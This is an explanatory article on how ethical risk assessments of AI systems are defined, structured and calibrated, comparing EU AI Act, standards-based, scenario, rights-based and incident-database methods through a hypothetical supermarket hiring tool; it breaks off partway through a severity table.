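# Assessing the ethical risk of AI systems: how assessment models are built, tuned and calibrated across risk levels

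## What ethical risk is and what an assessment produces

An ethical risk assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured judgement of how the system could harm or wrong people, and how seriously. The assessor starts with a description of the system and its use and ends with a rating, usually one of a few levels such as minimal or high. That level determines which safeguards or legal duties apply. The practice comes from safety engineering, where makers of machinery and medical devices have long had international standards for assessing risk. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, treat ethical risk assessment as the same procedure applied to a wider range of harms. They also note that research ethics committees were already doing essentially the same thing when they reviewed studies.

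### Definitions of ethical risk

The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, defines risk in Article 3 by two things taken together: how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A grave harm that almost never happens may therefore count as a smaller risk than a moderate one that happens every week.

This engineering-style definition fits poorly with the harms the Act addresses. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the wording presupposes that someone can calculate the risk, while the Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include human dignity, non-discrimination and a fair trial, none of which can be measured directly. Neither the legislature nor the Commission has presented a specific method for the calculation.

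The Act also does not define *ethical* risk. An assessor has to look to technical standards for a definition, and two of them give quite different ones.

British Standard BS 8611 is a guide to the ethical design of robots. Its first edition, the British Standards Institution's (BSI) *BS 8611:2016* (2016), defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard as anything that could cause such harm. It defines ethical risk as the probability that the harm occurs, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Severity here describes the exposure, whereas in the AI Act it describes the harm. Read strictly, the British definition could therefore count two hazards that are equally likely to do damage as equal risks, even if one of them does far worse damage. BSI withdrew that edition in March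 2023. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), counts psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards and treats every physical hazard as implying an ethical one.

IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) adopted as an international standard, defines ethical risk as a risk to ethical values, whereas BS 8611 defines it in terms of well-being. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and an ethical value as one that, within a human culture, "supports a judgment on what is right or wrong". This definition alone gives an assessor little guidance because it doesn't specify which values matter, so the standard's main content is a procedure for finding them. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) sets out three questions that a project team asks stakeholders. Which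 values would the system affect, for better or worse, if it were widely used? How would it affect people's character in the long run? And which principles do the team members think so important that they want society to keep them?

Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analysed a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a standard list of ethical principles and named privacy as the main issue. Another group didn't use the list but talked to customers in the shop, and named "helpfulness" because older shoppers wanted to find staff quickly and would share their location in return. A later step, in which managers and stakeholders rank the values and take account of law and existing guidelines, may well move privacy back up the ranking. But a procedure that finds the values that matter in a particular shop will also let two competent teams start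 from different values, and so look for different risks.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that none of this explains what separates ethical risk from legal, social or reputational risk. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system fails in one or more ethical responsibilities towards another stakeholder. A stakeholder is any person or group who may affect the system or be affected by it. They assume that only human beings are moral agents, so the AI system itself has no responsibilities. People who depend on someone else's decisions about the system are "at ethical risk" from that person's failure.

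Assessing ethical risk includes asking who decides, who gains and who bears the danger. Douglas and colleagues use the example of a company running robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, in a suburb. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and the company answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice, and they cannot stop the company from exposing them to its cars, short of campaigning for a ban. Douglas and colleagues borrow a term from republican political theory for the company's relationship to this second group. They call it domination, meaning arbitrary power over another person. The company's obligations to reduce the danger and account for its decisions keep dependence from becoming domination. So a passenger and a pedestrian might face the same chance of the same injury and still be in different moral positions, and a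 formula based only on probability and severity does not capture that difference.

The account helps an assessor decide which ethical risks to list, but helps very little in judging whether a risk is small or large, because the "possibility" of failing a duty doesn't indicate how large the risk is. It also presupposes some agreement on what people owe each other. In practice, an assessor needs the responsibilities described by Douglas and colleagues to identify ethical risks and the two components from the AI Act to grade them. For both purposes, ethical risk can be defined as the possibility that, through an AI system, those with responsibilities towards people harm or wrong them.

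### Why harms and wrongs come apart

That definition includes both harming and wronging because they are different. Harming people means setting back their interests, while wronging them means violating what they are owed, even if nothing bad follows. Douglas and colleagues give the example of someone who drives recklessly but hits nobody and damages nothing. There may be no harm, since no one ends up worse off, but the driver has arguably wronged everyone on the road by exposing them to a danger they should not have had to bear. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a job applicant loses out to a better candidate in a fair contest.

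Douglas and colleagues find the BS 8611 definition too narrow because it directs attention to consequences and can miss a violation that has none. One possible solution is to broaden "harm" to include wrongs, by counting every infringement of rights as damage to psychological or social well-being. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) partly do this in *EHAZOP*. Citing BS 8611, they hold that a user's perception of a hazard such as bias can itself be an ethical harm, whether or not any bias occurs.

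Stretching "harm" to cover wrongs fails in the cases that matter most, though. Suppose a program marks down an applicant because of her ethnic background. She never finds out, and her qualifications would have kept her off the shortlist anyway. She has still been treated unjustly, even though she noticed nothing and lost nothing. Douglas and colleagues cite a warning from Blackman's book *Ethical Machines* that equating harms with wrongs hides the cases where the two do not overlap. The AI Act covers some of these cases because its notion of harm includes interference with fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. That notion does not include wrongs that fall outside the listed rights and values.

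### The steps of an assessment

An assessment begins by describing how the system is used, because the same software can raise different concerns in different settings. For example, the AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, but Gasiola and colleagues note that it makes an exception when the same technology is used for medical or security purposes.

In a hypothetical example, a software company (the "provider" under the AI Act) sells a supermarket chain (the "deployer") a tool that ranks job applicants. The chain fills about 100 shop and warehouse vacancies a year and receives about 100 applications for each. Every applicant uploads a résumé and answers a short questionnaire. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles the past applications of people whom the chain hired and who stayed for at least a year, then lists the applicants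 in order of score. A recruiter reads the top twenty and decides whom to interview. She can look further down the list but rarely has time. Applicants know that the chain uses software to sort applications, but they do not see their scores or receive reasons.

After describing how the tool will be used, the assessor lists what could go wrong and for whom. The roles in Douglas and colleagues' account help with this. The provider and the chain make the decisions about the tool and gain from it, while the applicants bear most of the risk and have almost no say. A capable applicant might miss an interview because she spent three years caring for a parent and few past employees have a similar gap. The tool might rank a whole group of people lower if the chain seldom hired them before. Someone might steal the résumés. An applicant with a valid complaint might have nobody to take it to. Some applicants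 who would never have got the job may still be considered unfairly, which wrongs them even if it doesn't harm them.

For each item, the assessor then rates severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood, meaning how probable it is for a stated event, population and period. Stating these matters because "one applicant loses an interview unfairly" and "at least one applicant does so this year" are different events with different probabilities. The assessor combines the two ratings into one, and thresholds between the risk levels determine which level it falls in. The assessor then takes account of safeguards, such as a second reader for low-ranked applications or a way to appeal, and rates everything again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to be acceptable in any system that the Act classes as high-risk.

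Winfield and Winkle illustrate a finished assessment with RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with an internet connection, a chatbot, cameras for eyes and a child-minder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak remotely. The assessment lists the toy's hazards, and four of them are roughly as follows.

| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust by parents | Parents come to rely on the child-minder mode | High | Remove the mode |
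| Weak security | Hackers take over the cameras and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password practice |
| Deception of the child | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Uncanny appearance | The child becomes afraid of the bear | Low | Cartoon voice, early trials with children |

The exercise is useful mostly for its right-hand column, which led Winfield and Winkle to change the design and, in one case, to drop a feature. The levels are less sound, because Winfield and Winkle introduce the letters as ratings of likelihood and then label them as risk levels. They have either included severity without saying so or left it out. They also do not rate the risks again after listing the safeguards, so a reader cannot tell how much risk would remain with strong encryption. They do insist that designers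 repeat the assessment throughout the product's life and involve users as it goes into trials.

### Ordinal and numerical scales

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without specifying how much worse one level is than another. Any sum of these ratings therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If an assessor uses 1, 2 and 3, two medium risks add up to 4 and outweigh one high risk. If high is 10 instead, the levels keep their order, but the high risk now outweighs the two medium ones. The original ratings provide no basis for choosing between these numberings.

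On a numerical scale, equal distances represent equal differences. If the scale also has a true zero, as it does for euros and probabilities, ratios are meaningful too, so a loss of €200 is twice a loss of €100, and a 10 percent chance is twice a 5 percent chance. Likelihood fits a numerical scale even if the number is hard to find, but severity often does not. Courts sometimes award money for a violated right. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But an award for one breach does not provide a unit for measuring freedom of expression or the rule of law, and in its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money.

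Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour ordinal comparison for severity. They argue that judges already make such comparisons when deciding that one right outweighs another in a particular case. Some proposals they survey go further and space the levels geometrically, so that each step up multiplies the severity by a fixed factor. This allows more arithmetic but requires a justification for the assumed distances between levels.

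### Three senses of calibration

People who work on AI risk use "calibration" in three senses, and an assessment can be calibrated in one sense but not in another.

In law and policy, "calibration" usually means making duties proportionate to risk. Gasiola and colleagues use it this way when they describe the AI Act as calibrating the intensity of regulation. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) says on its *Risk levels* page that higher risk brings stricter regulation, so spam filters and product suggestions face few rules or none. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) came to a similar view in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) after inviting public comments. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" scheme, in which every system meets some minimum standard and riskier ones meet additional obligations. Even a proportionate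 law will attach the wrong duties to the hiring tool if an assessor puts it at the wrong risk level.

Calibration can also mean that different assessors use the risk levels in the same way, so that "medium" means the same to each of them. This may not happen by itself. Winfield and Winkle call ethical risk assessment a subjective process and observe that there are no agreed measures of psychological hazards such as over-trust. They add that the risk of psychological harm may differ between people from different cultures, and they advise designers not to rely on their own judgement. Even if assessors agreed, their ratings could still be wrong, because they might share the same blind spot.

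In the statistical sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 40 percent of the days for which she gives a 40 percent chance of rain. Checking this requires many forecasts, a record of what happened, and a definition of what counts as rain. Gasiola and colleagues show that "40 percent" might refer to the chance of any rain that day, the share of the day that will be wet, or the share of the region that will get wet, and a forecast can be right on one reading and badly wrong on another. If an assessor rates the likelihood of unfair rejection as "medium", nobody can test that rating in this way unless the word stands for a range of probabilities. Even with a number, somebody has to be able to count the unfair rejections, and an applicant who never learns why she missed the shortlist is unlikely to report one.

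## The main assessment methods and how each finds harms

A harm that nobody identifies gets no rating and no safeguard. Assessors identify harms in four main ways: answering prepared questions, constructing scenarios, going through a catalogue of rights, and looking up what has gone wrong with similar systems. Many assessments mix these methods, and any method can include talking to the people the system will affect.

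### Questionnaires and checklists

A questionnaire records what earlier assessors learned, so a team with no training in ethics can start work at once. One example is the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for government departments and other public bodies. It contains well over a hundred questions in nine categories: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. One fairness question is whether any variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Under redress, the team considers whether people who think a system has harmed or wronged them can challenge its output.

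An "AI governance officer" leads the team, which should include engineers, data and security specialists, lawyers, experts in the service concerned and end users. The team enters each risk in a workbook and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and the workbook multiplies the two scores. The team then compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided in advance to accept. The team can avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. This process produces a register of scored risks with a planned treatment for each.

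The toolkit's main weakness in finding harms is that it defines a risk as "a potential future event that affects your objectives", meaning the department's objectives. It groups its examples of impact under business, staff, service users and reputation. It lists "ethical concerns" under reputation and suggests measuring them by the number of reported breaches or controversies, so a wrong that nobody reports would not be counted. But equity and fairness have their own entry under service users, as an impact that can't be quantified. The team has to agree on a sensible score for it with stakeholders and experts.

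The format also lets a team answer "yes" to a question that begins "Have you considered" without finding anything out. The UK government warns that the list is not exhaustive and tells teams to think of as many scenarios as they can, but after a hundred questions a team may well feel that it has finished. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide to responsible AI practice, adds that organisations often carry out such an assessment only once, and that assessing risks can draw effort away from reducing them. CSIRO has also compiled a bank of questions from five existing frameworks, which fills gaps in any single framework, though all five may lack a question about a new harm.

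### Scenario methods

A scenario method starts from a particular setting and works out how harm could occur there. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) developed theirs in *AI Risk Assessment* in response to drafts of the AI Act, which sorted systems mainly by field of use. They wanted the risk level to depend on the circumstances, so that the same system could be high-risk in one setting and limited-risk in another.

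Novelli and colleagues borrowed the structure from climate research. The damage from a flood depends on the rain (hazard), how many people live in the valley (exposure), how well they can cope (vulnerability) and whether the dykes hold (response). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the first three terms, and later researchers added response, meaning the measures already in place. Novelli and colleagues call these four the determinants of risk. Each has its own drivers, the facts that make it larger or smaller. Their main example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

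| Determinant | What it covers | Drivers in the reoffending example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of possible harm | An opaque model, outdated or incomplete data, a test that doesn't measure what it should |
| Exposure | People and values within reach of the hazard | Defendants, equality, the right to a defence |
| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them more susceptible | Ethnicity combined with poverty, judges and lawyers who cannot interpret the predictions |
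| Response | Existing measures against the harm | Data quality standards, human oversight, a ban on using postcodes |

A checklist might list bad data and an opaque model separately, but a scenario also requires the assessor to consider how they interact. Risk drivers may add up, as when a system threatens both asylum seekers' privacy and their right to asylum. They may compound, as when biased data does more damage because nobody can see how the model reaches its predictions. One driver may also trigger another, as when a system that keeps people out of education also damages equality and eventually democratic legitimacy. The assessor then considers factors outside the system. Unclear liability law can make a wrong prediction worse for the victim, and regulation creates its own risks, such as the loss of a banned system's benefits.

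To grade the scenario, the assessor estimates likelihood from the hazard and response drivers, and severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The assessor then uses a five-by-five grid to convert the two estimates into one of the Act's four risk levels. For example, a "serious" harm is rated high risk if its likelihood is between 20 and 40 percent, but minimal risk if it is below 20 percent. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in some cells differently.

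The resulting level then has to pass a proportionality test, which they take from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Every risk level above minimal brings duties or a ban, and these get in the way of whatever good the system was meant to do. The test has three parts. The restriction must promote at least one of the values at stake. No alternative may promote that value equally well while doing less damage to the others. And the importance of what the restriction protects must justify what it sacrifices. For this last part, Novelli and colleagues use a simplified version of Alexy's "weight formula", which with shorter symbols is:

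W = (I × A) ÷ (C × B)

I measures how strongly the risk level interferes with the value the system serves, such as public safety. C measures how important it is, in this scenario, to protect the value the system endangers, such as privacy. A and B are the general weights of the two values. I is 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable, which means a ban. The assessor chooses the other three numbers from a similar scale. A result between 1 and 4 means the risk level is proportionate. Below 1 the level is too lenient, and above 4 it is too strict. The range extends above 1 because it follows a principle from British safety law, under which people must keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

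The drafts of the Act banned the reoffending program, so I is 16. Novelli and colleagues give safety a general weight of 4. They give the competing principle, criminal culpability, a 4 for both general weight and concrete importance. The result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, just inside the range, and they conclude that the ban is appropriate.

The same numbers also support treating the program as only high-risk, which lowers I to 4 and gives a result of 1, just inside the other end of the range. The test therefore approves both options in the most important choice, whether to ban the program or allow it with safeguards. If the assessor lowers the importance of culpability from 4 to 2, the ban scores 8 and fails. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and offer theirs mainly to make the reasoning clear.

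Their method takes a lot of work. They suggest that the European Commission could list the main drivers for each field and set the general weights, and leave national authorities or deployers to write the scenarios. They also admit that the complexity might deter some companies from using AI in the short run. The method gives an assessor a good chance of finding harms that arise from several causes at once, but only if she can imagine the chain of events. Since a scenario usually runs from a cause to some damage, she can also easily leave out an injustice that changes nothing for the victim.

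### Rights-based impact assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured assessment of how a system could interfere with people's legal rights. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), the assessor analyses each right separately, and a benefit to one right cannot compensate for harm to another when rating risks. The proportionality test, by contrast, allows a large enough gain in safety to outweigh a loss of privacy.

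Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, turns this into a procedure for researchers who apply for EU funding. He prepared the guidance in May 2026 for the European Commission's research directorate, which offers it as advice without official status. The research team first plans and scopes the assessment, which includes describing the system and its setting. It then identifies the rights at stake, using an annex with examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These can include rights that are not obviously relevant. For instance, a companion robot for schoolchildren may convey values to them, so the assessment has to consider freedom of thought and religion as well as cultural and linguistic diversity.

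The team next analyses the risk to each right. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the team weighs the probability of harm, the number of people at risk, the seriousness of the harm and the difficulty of undoing it. Each right then receives one of four levels, from low to very high. The team does not calculate a numerical score or an average, so a system may receive "low" for data protection and "very high" for non-discrimination. In the last stage, risk management, the team decides what to do about each risk. Ethics reviewers have their own checklist and should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

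Many organisations already carry out data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. In principle these cover other rights too, but Mantelero argues that in practice assessors pay little attention to those rights because they justify their decisions in data protection terms. An assessor who approached the hiring tool this way might treat an unfair ranking as a problem of inaccurate data and never consider discrimination as a wrong in itself.

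The Catalan data protection authority has turned an earlier model from a working group led by Mantelero into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software guides the user through a description of the system, a selection of rights, four ratings for each right, safeguards and a new rating of the residual risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

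Article 27 of the AI Act will make a rights assessment compulsory from 2 December 2027 for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Once it is final, these deployers will have to use it and report the results to a supervisory authority. The supermarket chain in the example falls outside this group, even though the Act treats hiring tools as high-risk, so it would be doing the assessment voluntarily.

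HUDERIA is a non-binding method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) begins with risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The team looks for them in the field where the system will operate, in the system's design, and in the way people will use it. A history of discrimination in the sector is one such factor, and poorly trained staff could be another. The team then maps possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and decides how much further work the system needs. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* overview, this sorting step spares low-risk systems an excessive burden. Systems with significant risks go on to consultation with affected people, a full assessment, and a plan for safeguards and remedies. The sorting is sensible, but because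 it happens before the consultation, a team that misses a serious harm at the start may never consult the people who would have revealed it.

ISO/IEC 42005 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025) is a looser framework that offers guidance on assessing how AI systems and their foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups or society. It covers when to assess a system, how to document the results and how to fit the assessment into an organisation's existing risk management. Companies can use it across different legal systems more easily than a method based on the EU Charter, but it gives an assessor less reason to consider a particular right, such as freedom of association, that she might otherwise overlook.

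A catalogue of rights is especially good for identifying wrongs that do no measurable damage, but it works less well for concerns that no right clearly covers. For example, recruiters who rely on the hiring tool for years may lose the ability to judge applications themselves. The UK toolkit lists the loss of human skills as a possible impact, but an assessor working through the Charter could easily miss it.

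### Databases of past incidents

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. An assessor searches for systems like the one she is assessing, reads what happened and asks whether it could happen again. This gives her a list of precedents, perhaps with a count for each type of harm. AI Harmonics, a scoring method, also starts from incident data. The UK government advises departments to analyse past incidents, but notes that there is little historical data on AI.

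These harms have already happened, so nobody has to argue about whether they are far-fetched. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Anyone assessing the supermarket's tool would learn from this case to look for words that reveal an applicant's sex, even if the application form doesn't ask for it.

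The case also shows that which harms get recorded depends on who is able to report them. Reuters learned of the problem from people familiar with the project, since the women whose résumés the program marked down were in no position to report it. This kind of reporting bias can make the rarer of two harms look more common. Suppose that AI systems cause 10,000 unfair rejections and 20 car crashes in a year, and that one in 1,000 of the rejections and every crash reaches the database. The database will then contain 10 rejections and 20 crashes, so crashes will appear twice as common even though there were 500 times as many rejections.

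News coverage skews incident databases in other ways. The press reports more on famous companies than on regional supermarket chains, and more on sudden accidents than on a gradual loss of skill. It may not report the tenth case of a familiar problem at all. Databases that rely mainly on English-language media will also miss much of what happens elsewhere. A wholly new use of AI has no incidents yet, so an assessor can't judge its safety from their absence.

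Compulsory reporting can correct some of this. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. But providers can report only what they know about, and they, like journalists, don't hear about applicants who never learn why they weren't shortlisted. An incident database is therefore useful for finding harms to add to the list, but a harm's absence from the database is a poor reason to remove it.

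### What consulting affected people adds and costs

An assessor who works only with the tool may not know how people end up in the situations it misjudges. A former carer could explain that she did the accounts for a relative's shop during the three years that look empty on her résumé. Someone who applies on a phone might point out that the upload page scrambles his document. Neither has to know that the tool has treated them unfairly, because they can describe their circumstances and the assessor can work out how the tool will handle those circumstances.

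The AI Act does little to make such conversations happen. One of its introductory recitals suggests involving stakeholders in the rights assessment, but Article 27 does not require it. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) wants affected people to take part from the outset and have real influence, and it wants an assessment to be able to stop a deployment. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, argues that an assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system. A consultation that begins after the chain has signed the contract can do little more than justify the decision.

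Consultation takes time and money. If the chain interviewed thirty rejected applicants for an hour each, and every interview took another two hours to arrange and write up, that would be 90 hours of work, more than two weeks for one person. The chain should probably pay the applicants as well. Many of them will not reply to a company that has just turned them down, and those who do may be unusually angry or keen to be hired next time. The provider may also refuse to explain the scoring in detail in case applicants tailor their résumés to it, so participants could comment on only part of the system.

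Participants may also disagree with one another. *Proposing PaFRIA* describes a participatory rights assessment for deployers, which its designers refined over several rounds with deployers, affected users and experts. The rounds revealed six clusters of tensions, which the designers turned into principles for the process. In the supermarket's case, former carers might want the tool to ignore career gaps, while applicants with unbroken records might think their experience deserves credit. Consulting both groups gives the assessor a better list of harms, but somebody still has to decide between the groups' competing claims.

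### Two methods applied to the hiring tool

Different methods produce different lists of harms from the same facts. In the supermarket's case, the recruiter usually reads only the top twenty applications for each vacancy, so about 8,000 of the year's 10,000 applications probably go unread.

An assessor who uses the scenario method begins with the hazard, a score based on resemblance to past employees. The exposed people are the applicants, and those with unusual careers are especially vulnerable. The response is weak because the recruiter seldom gets beyond the top twenty. From these facts, the assessor sees that a former carer who applies for ten vacancies may get a similarly low score each time. Ten recruiters who each read her application might have disagreed about her, and one interview could have been enough to get her a job. The assessor also considers what happens next year if the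 provider updates the tool with data on the people it helped to select. The new data will again contain few carers, so the tool will continue to rank them low.

An assessor using the Charter starts with the rights. Under non-discrimination, she lists an applicant whom the tool marks down for her ethnic background, even though that applicant would have missed the shortlist anyway. Under freedom of association, she lists an applicant who deletes five years as a trade union representative from his résumé because he suspects that the software will count them against him. He has given something up even if the tool ignores union work. Under the right to an effective remedy, she notes that applicants receive no reasons, so they have almost nothing to base a complaint on.

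| Possible harm or wrong | Scenario method | Rights-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A capable carer misses an interview because of a career gap | Likely to find it | Likely to find it, as possible indirect discrimination |
| The same carer gets a low score for every vacancy | Likely to find it | May miss it if the assessor considers one decision at a time |
| New data repeats the pattern the following year | Likely to find it | May miss it |
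| The tool marks down an applicant for her ethnicity, but she would have failed anyway | May miss it, since the outcome is the same | Likely to find it |
| An applicant hides his union work | May miss it, since the tool does nothing to him | Likely to find it |
| Rejected applicants cannot tell whether they have grounds for complaint | Likely to find it, as a weak response | Likely to find it |

A careful assessor could find all six harms with either method, but each method makes some of them much easier to overlook. The two lists also lead to different safeguards. To deal with repeated rejection, the chain could have its recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications for every vacancy. That would not help the applicant who hides his union work. He needs the chain to tell him, before he applies, which parts of his résumé the tool uses.

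## Rating the severity of harms that resist measurement

After listing the possible harms, the assessor has to judge how bad each one would be. Some harms on the hiring tool's list are fairly easy to rate. If thieves steal a résumé and use it to borrow money in the applicant's name, the loss appears on a bank statement. It is much harder to rate the harm to a former carer who gets a low score for every vacancy, or to an applicant who deletes his union work from his résumé because he distrusts the software.

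### Why ethical harms have no obvious size

Many of these harms leave no visible trace. Gasiola and colleagues contrast them with physical injuries and financial losses. If a company monitors a person without her consent, she may lose some control over her life, worry about what will happen to the data, or stop doing things she would otherwise do, but none of this produces a medical record or a bill. Similarly, the only sign of harm to the applicant with the union work is a line missing from his résumé.

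The severity of a harm also depends on who judges it. A home may be worth far more to the family living in it than its market price. European courts sometimes consider how serious an interference seems to the person affected, to a group or to society as a whole. But people don't always know what has happened to them. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) borrows two examples from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. In one, a woman believes that a platform is hiding her posts, but they are just unpopular. In the other, a man feels safe because a platform promises to anonymise his data, but the anonymisation is flawed and outsiders could identify him. An assessor who relied on their feelings would record a harm to the woman and none to the man.

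Some harms are spread so thinly that no particular person seems to suffer them. Suppose that 1,000 of the year's 10,000 applications come from former carers, and that the tool lowers the chance of an interview for each from 5 percent to 3 percent. Carers then get 20 fewer interviews, but no one can tell which 20 applications would have succeeded. An assessor who looks at the carers one at a time might call the harm trivial, because each lost only a small chance of an interview. Gasiola and colleagues note that tracing all such effects can become a huge task for a system with millions of users.

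Even with perfect information about each harm, assessors would still have trouble comparing them, because harms have no common unit. Nobody can say how many weeks of worry about a stolen résumé equal one unfair rejection. *Recital 48* of the EU AI Act calls for considering children's vulnerabilities and for counting the right to environmental protection when judging severity. A single scale would therefore have to cover both a child's trust in a chatbot and the emissions of a data centre.

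### Putting a price on harm

Money is the usual common unit, and it works reasonably well for some rights. Gasiola and colleagues give the rights to property and to conduct a business as examples. Courts have also awarded sums for violations of the rights to life, bodily integrity and data protection. The €400 award described earlier was for a data protection violation in *Bindl v Commission*, and the details of that case show that an assessor can infer little from such a sum.

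In March 2022, a man living in Germany registered for an event on a European Commission website using its "Sign in with Facebook" link. The link sent his IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States. The Commission had not then recognised American data protection as adequate and had no other safeguard in place. *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the judges found a sufficiently serious breach of the law. They described the damage as "some uncertainty" about how others were processing his data, and ordered the Commission to pay the €400 he had claimed. The court's summary gives no calculation for that amount.

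He also claimed €800 for a breach of his right of access to information, but got nothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that he had not proved any actual and certain damage from the Commission's delay in answering him. He had already received a partial reply to a similar request, which made the delay matter less. His failure to prove damage doesn't show that keeping people waiting for information they are entitled to is harmless, but an assessor who used these awards as a severity scale would enter 0 for the delay and 400 for the data transfer.

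Awards of this kind do cover some of the harms that leave no trace. Malgieri and Santos point out that EU judges have set no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The judges also accept that fear of future misuse can count as damage. Still, someone has to discover the breach, sue, and prove both the damage and its cause. The rejected applicants in the supermarket example would rarely discover the breach, so court records would contain few awards that could be used to put a monetary value on the harm to them.

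If the assessor nevertheless priced each unfair rejection at €400, 1,000 of them would total €400,000. The supermarket chain could compare this with what the tool saves in recruiters' wages and might find that the savings are larger. Making that comparison assumes that the chain may buy fair consideration from applicants without asking them.

### Ordered scales and their parameters

Most rights assessments rate severity on a few ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, rather than in money. The assessor then needs criteria for choosing a level. Malgieri and Santos complain that the criteria in many methods, such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", are just synonyms for severity. Mantelero's 2024 scheme separates the gravity of a harm from the effort needed to overcome it and reverse its effects, and it divides gravity into intensity, consequences and duration. Malgieri and Santos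 find these elements useful but want more concrete guidance.

Their own catalogue has three parts. The assessor first considers how serious the breach is in law, including how long it lasts, how many people it involves and whether it is reversible. She then considers how serious it seems to society, to the groups most affected and to individuals. Finally, she considers its effects on people's lives, such as lost income, wasted time, poor health or damaged relationships. She rates each parameter low, medium or high.

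The table below applies some of these parameters to two of the hiring tool's possible harms. The ratings are illustrative, and "high" always means the parameter makes the harm more severe.

| Parameter | Carer ranked low for every vacancy | Theft of all résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity in law | High: possible discrimination | Medium: poor data security |
| Duration | High: continues as long as the chain uses the tool | Low: a single theft |
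| Reversibility | Medium: she can be interviewed later, but the earlier jobs have gone | High: nobody can recall the copies |
| Number of people | Medium: several hundred carers | High: everyone who applied |
| Vulnerability | High: many have been out of paid work for years | Medium: varies widely |
| Perception | Low: she doesn't know about it | High: the chain has to tell people |

The exercise makes the assessor look at facts she might otherwise skip, and someone who disagrees can point to a particular cell. It doesn't settle which harm is worse. Malgieri and Santos accept this. They say severity is not a straightforward calculation and a human has to consider the interference as a whole.

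Each parameter for rating severity has limits. A short violation can be worse than a long one, so duration means little by itself. Counting the laws broken can also mislead. A company that obtains people's consent without telling them they can withdraw it infringes at least four provisions of the GDPR, but all four serve the same purpose. Fines are a rough guide to severity, since the GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover for breaches of its basic principles and half as much for many other failures. But legislators also set fines to deter companies, so a large fine may reflect how tempting a breach is as well as how much it harms people.

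Vulnerability is perhaps the easiest parameter to defend. Malgieri and Santos give more weight to a breach when it affects children or when one party depends on the other, as employees, pupils and patients do. Society's perception of how serious a breach is may be harder to defend as a parameter, because prejudice and misinformation can distort it. Asking experts instead may only present a political choice as an expert judgment.

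Some methods rate severity with numbers instead of words. A worked example for a loan system, published in the law journal MediaLaws (2025), rates the intensity of the interference with each right and the effort needed to remedy it, then averages the two to get the severity. These are five of its nine rows for the system before deployment.

| Right | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Severity |
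|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Property | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 |
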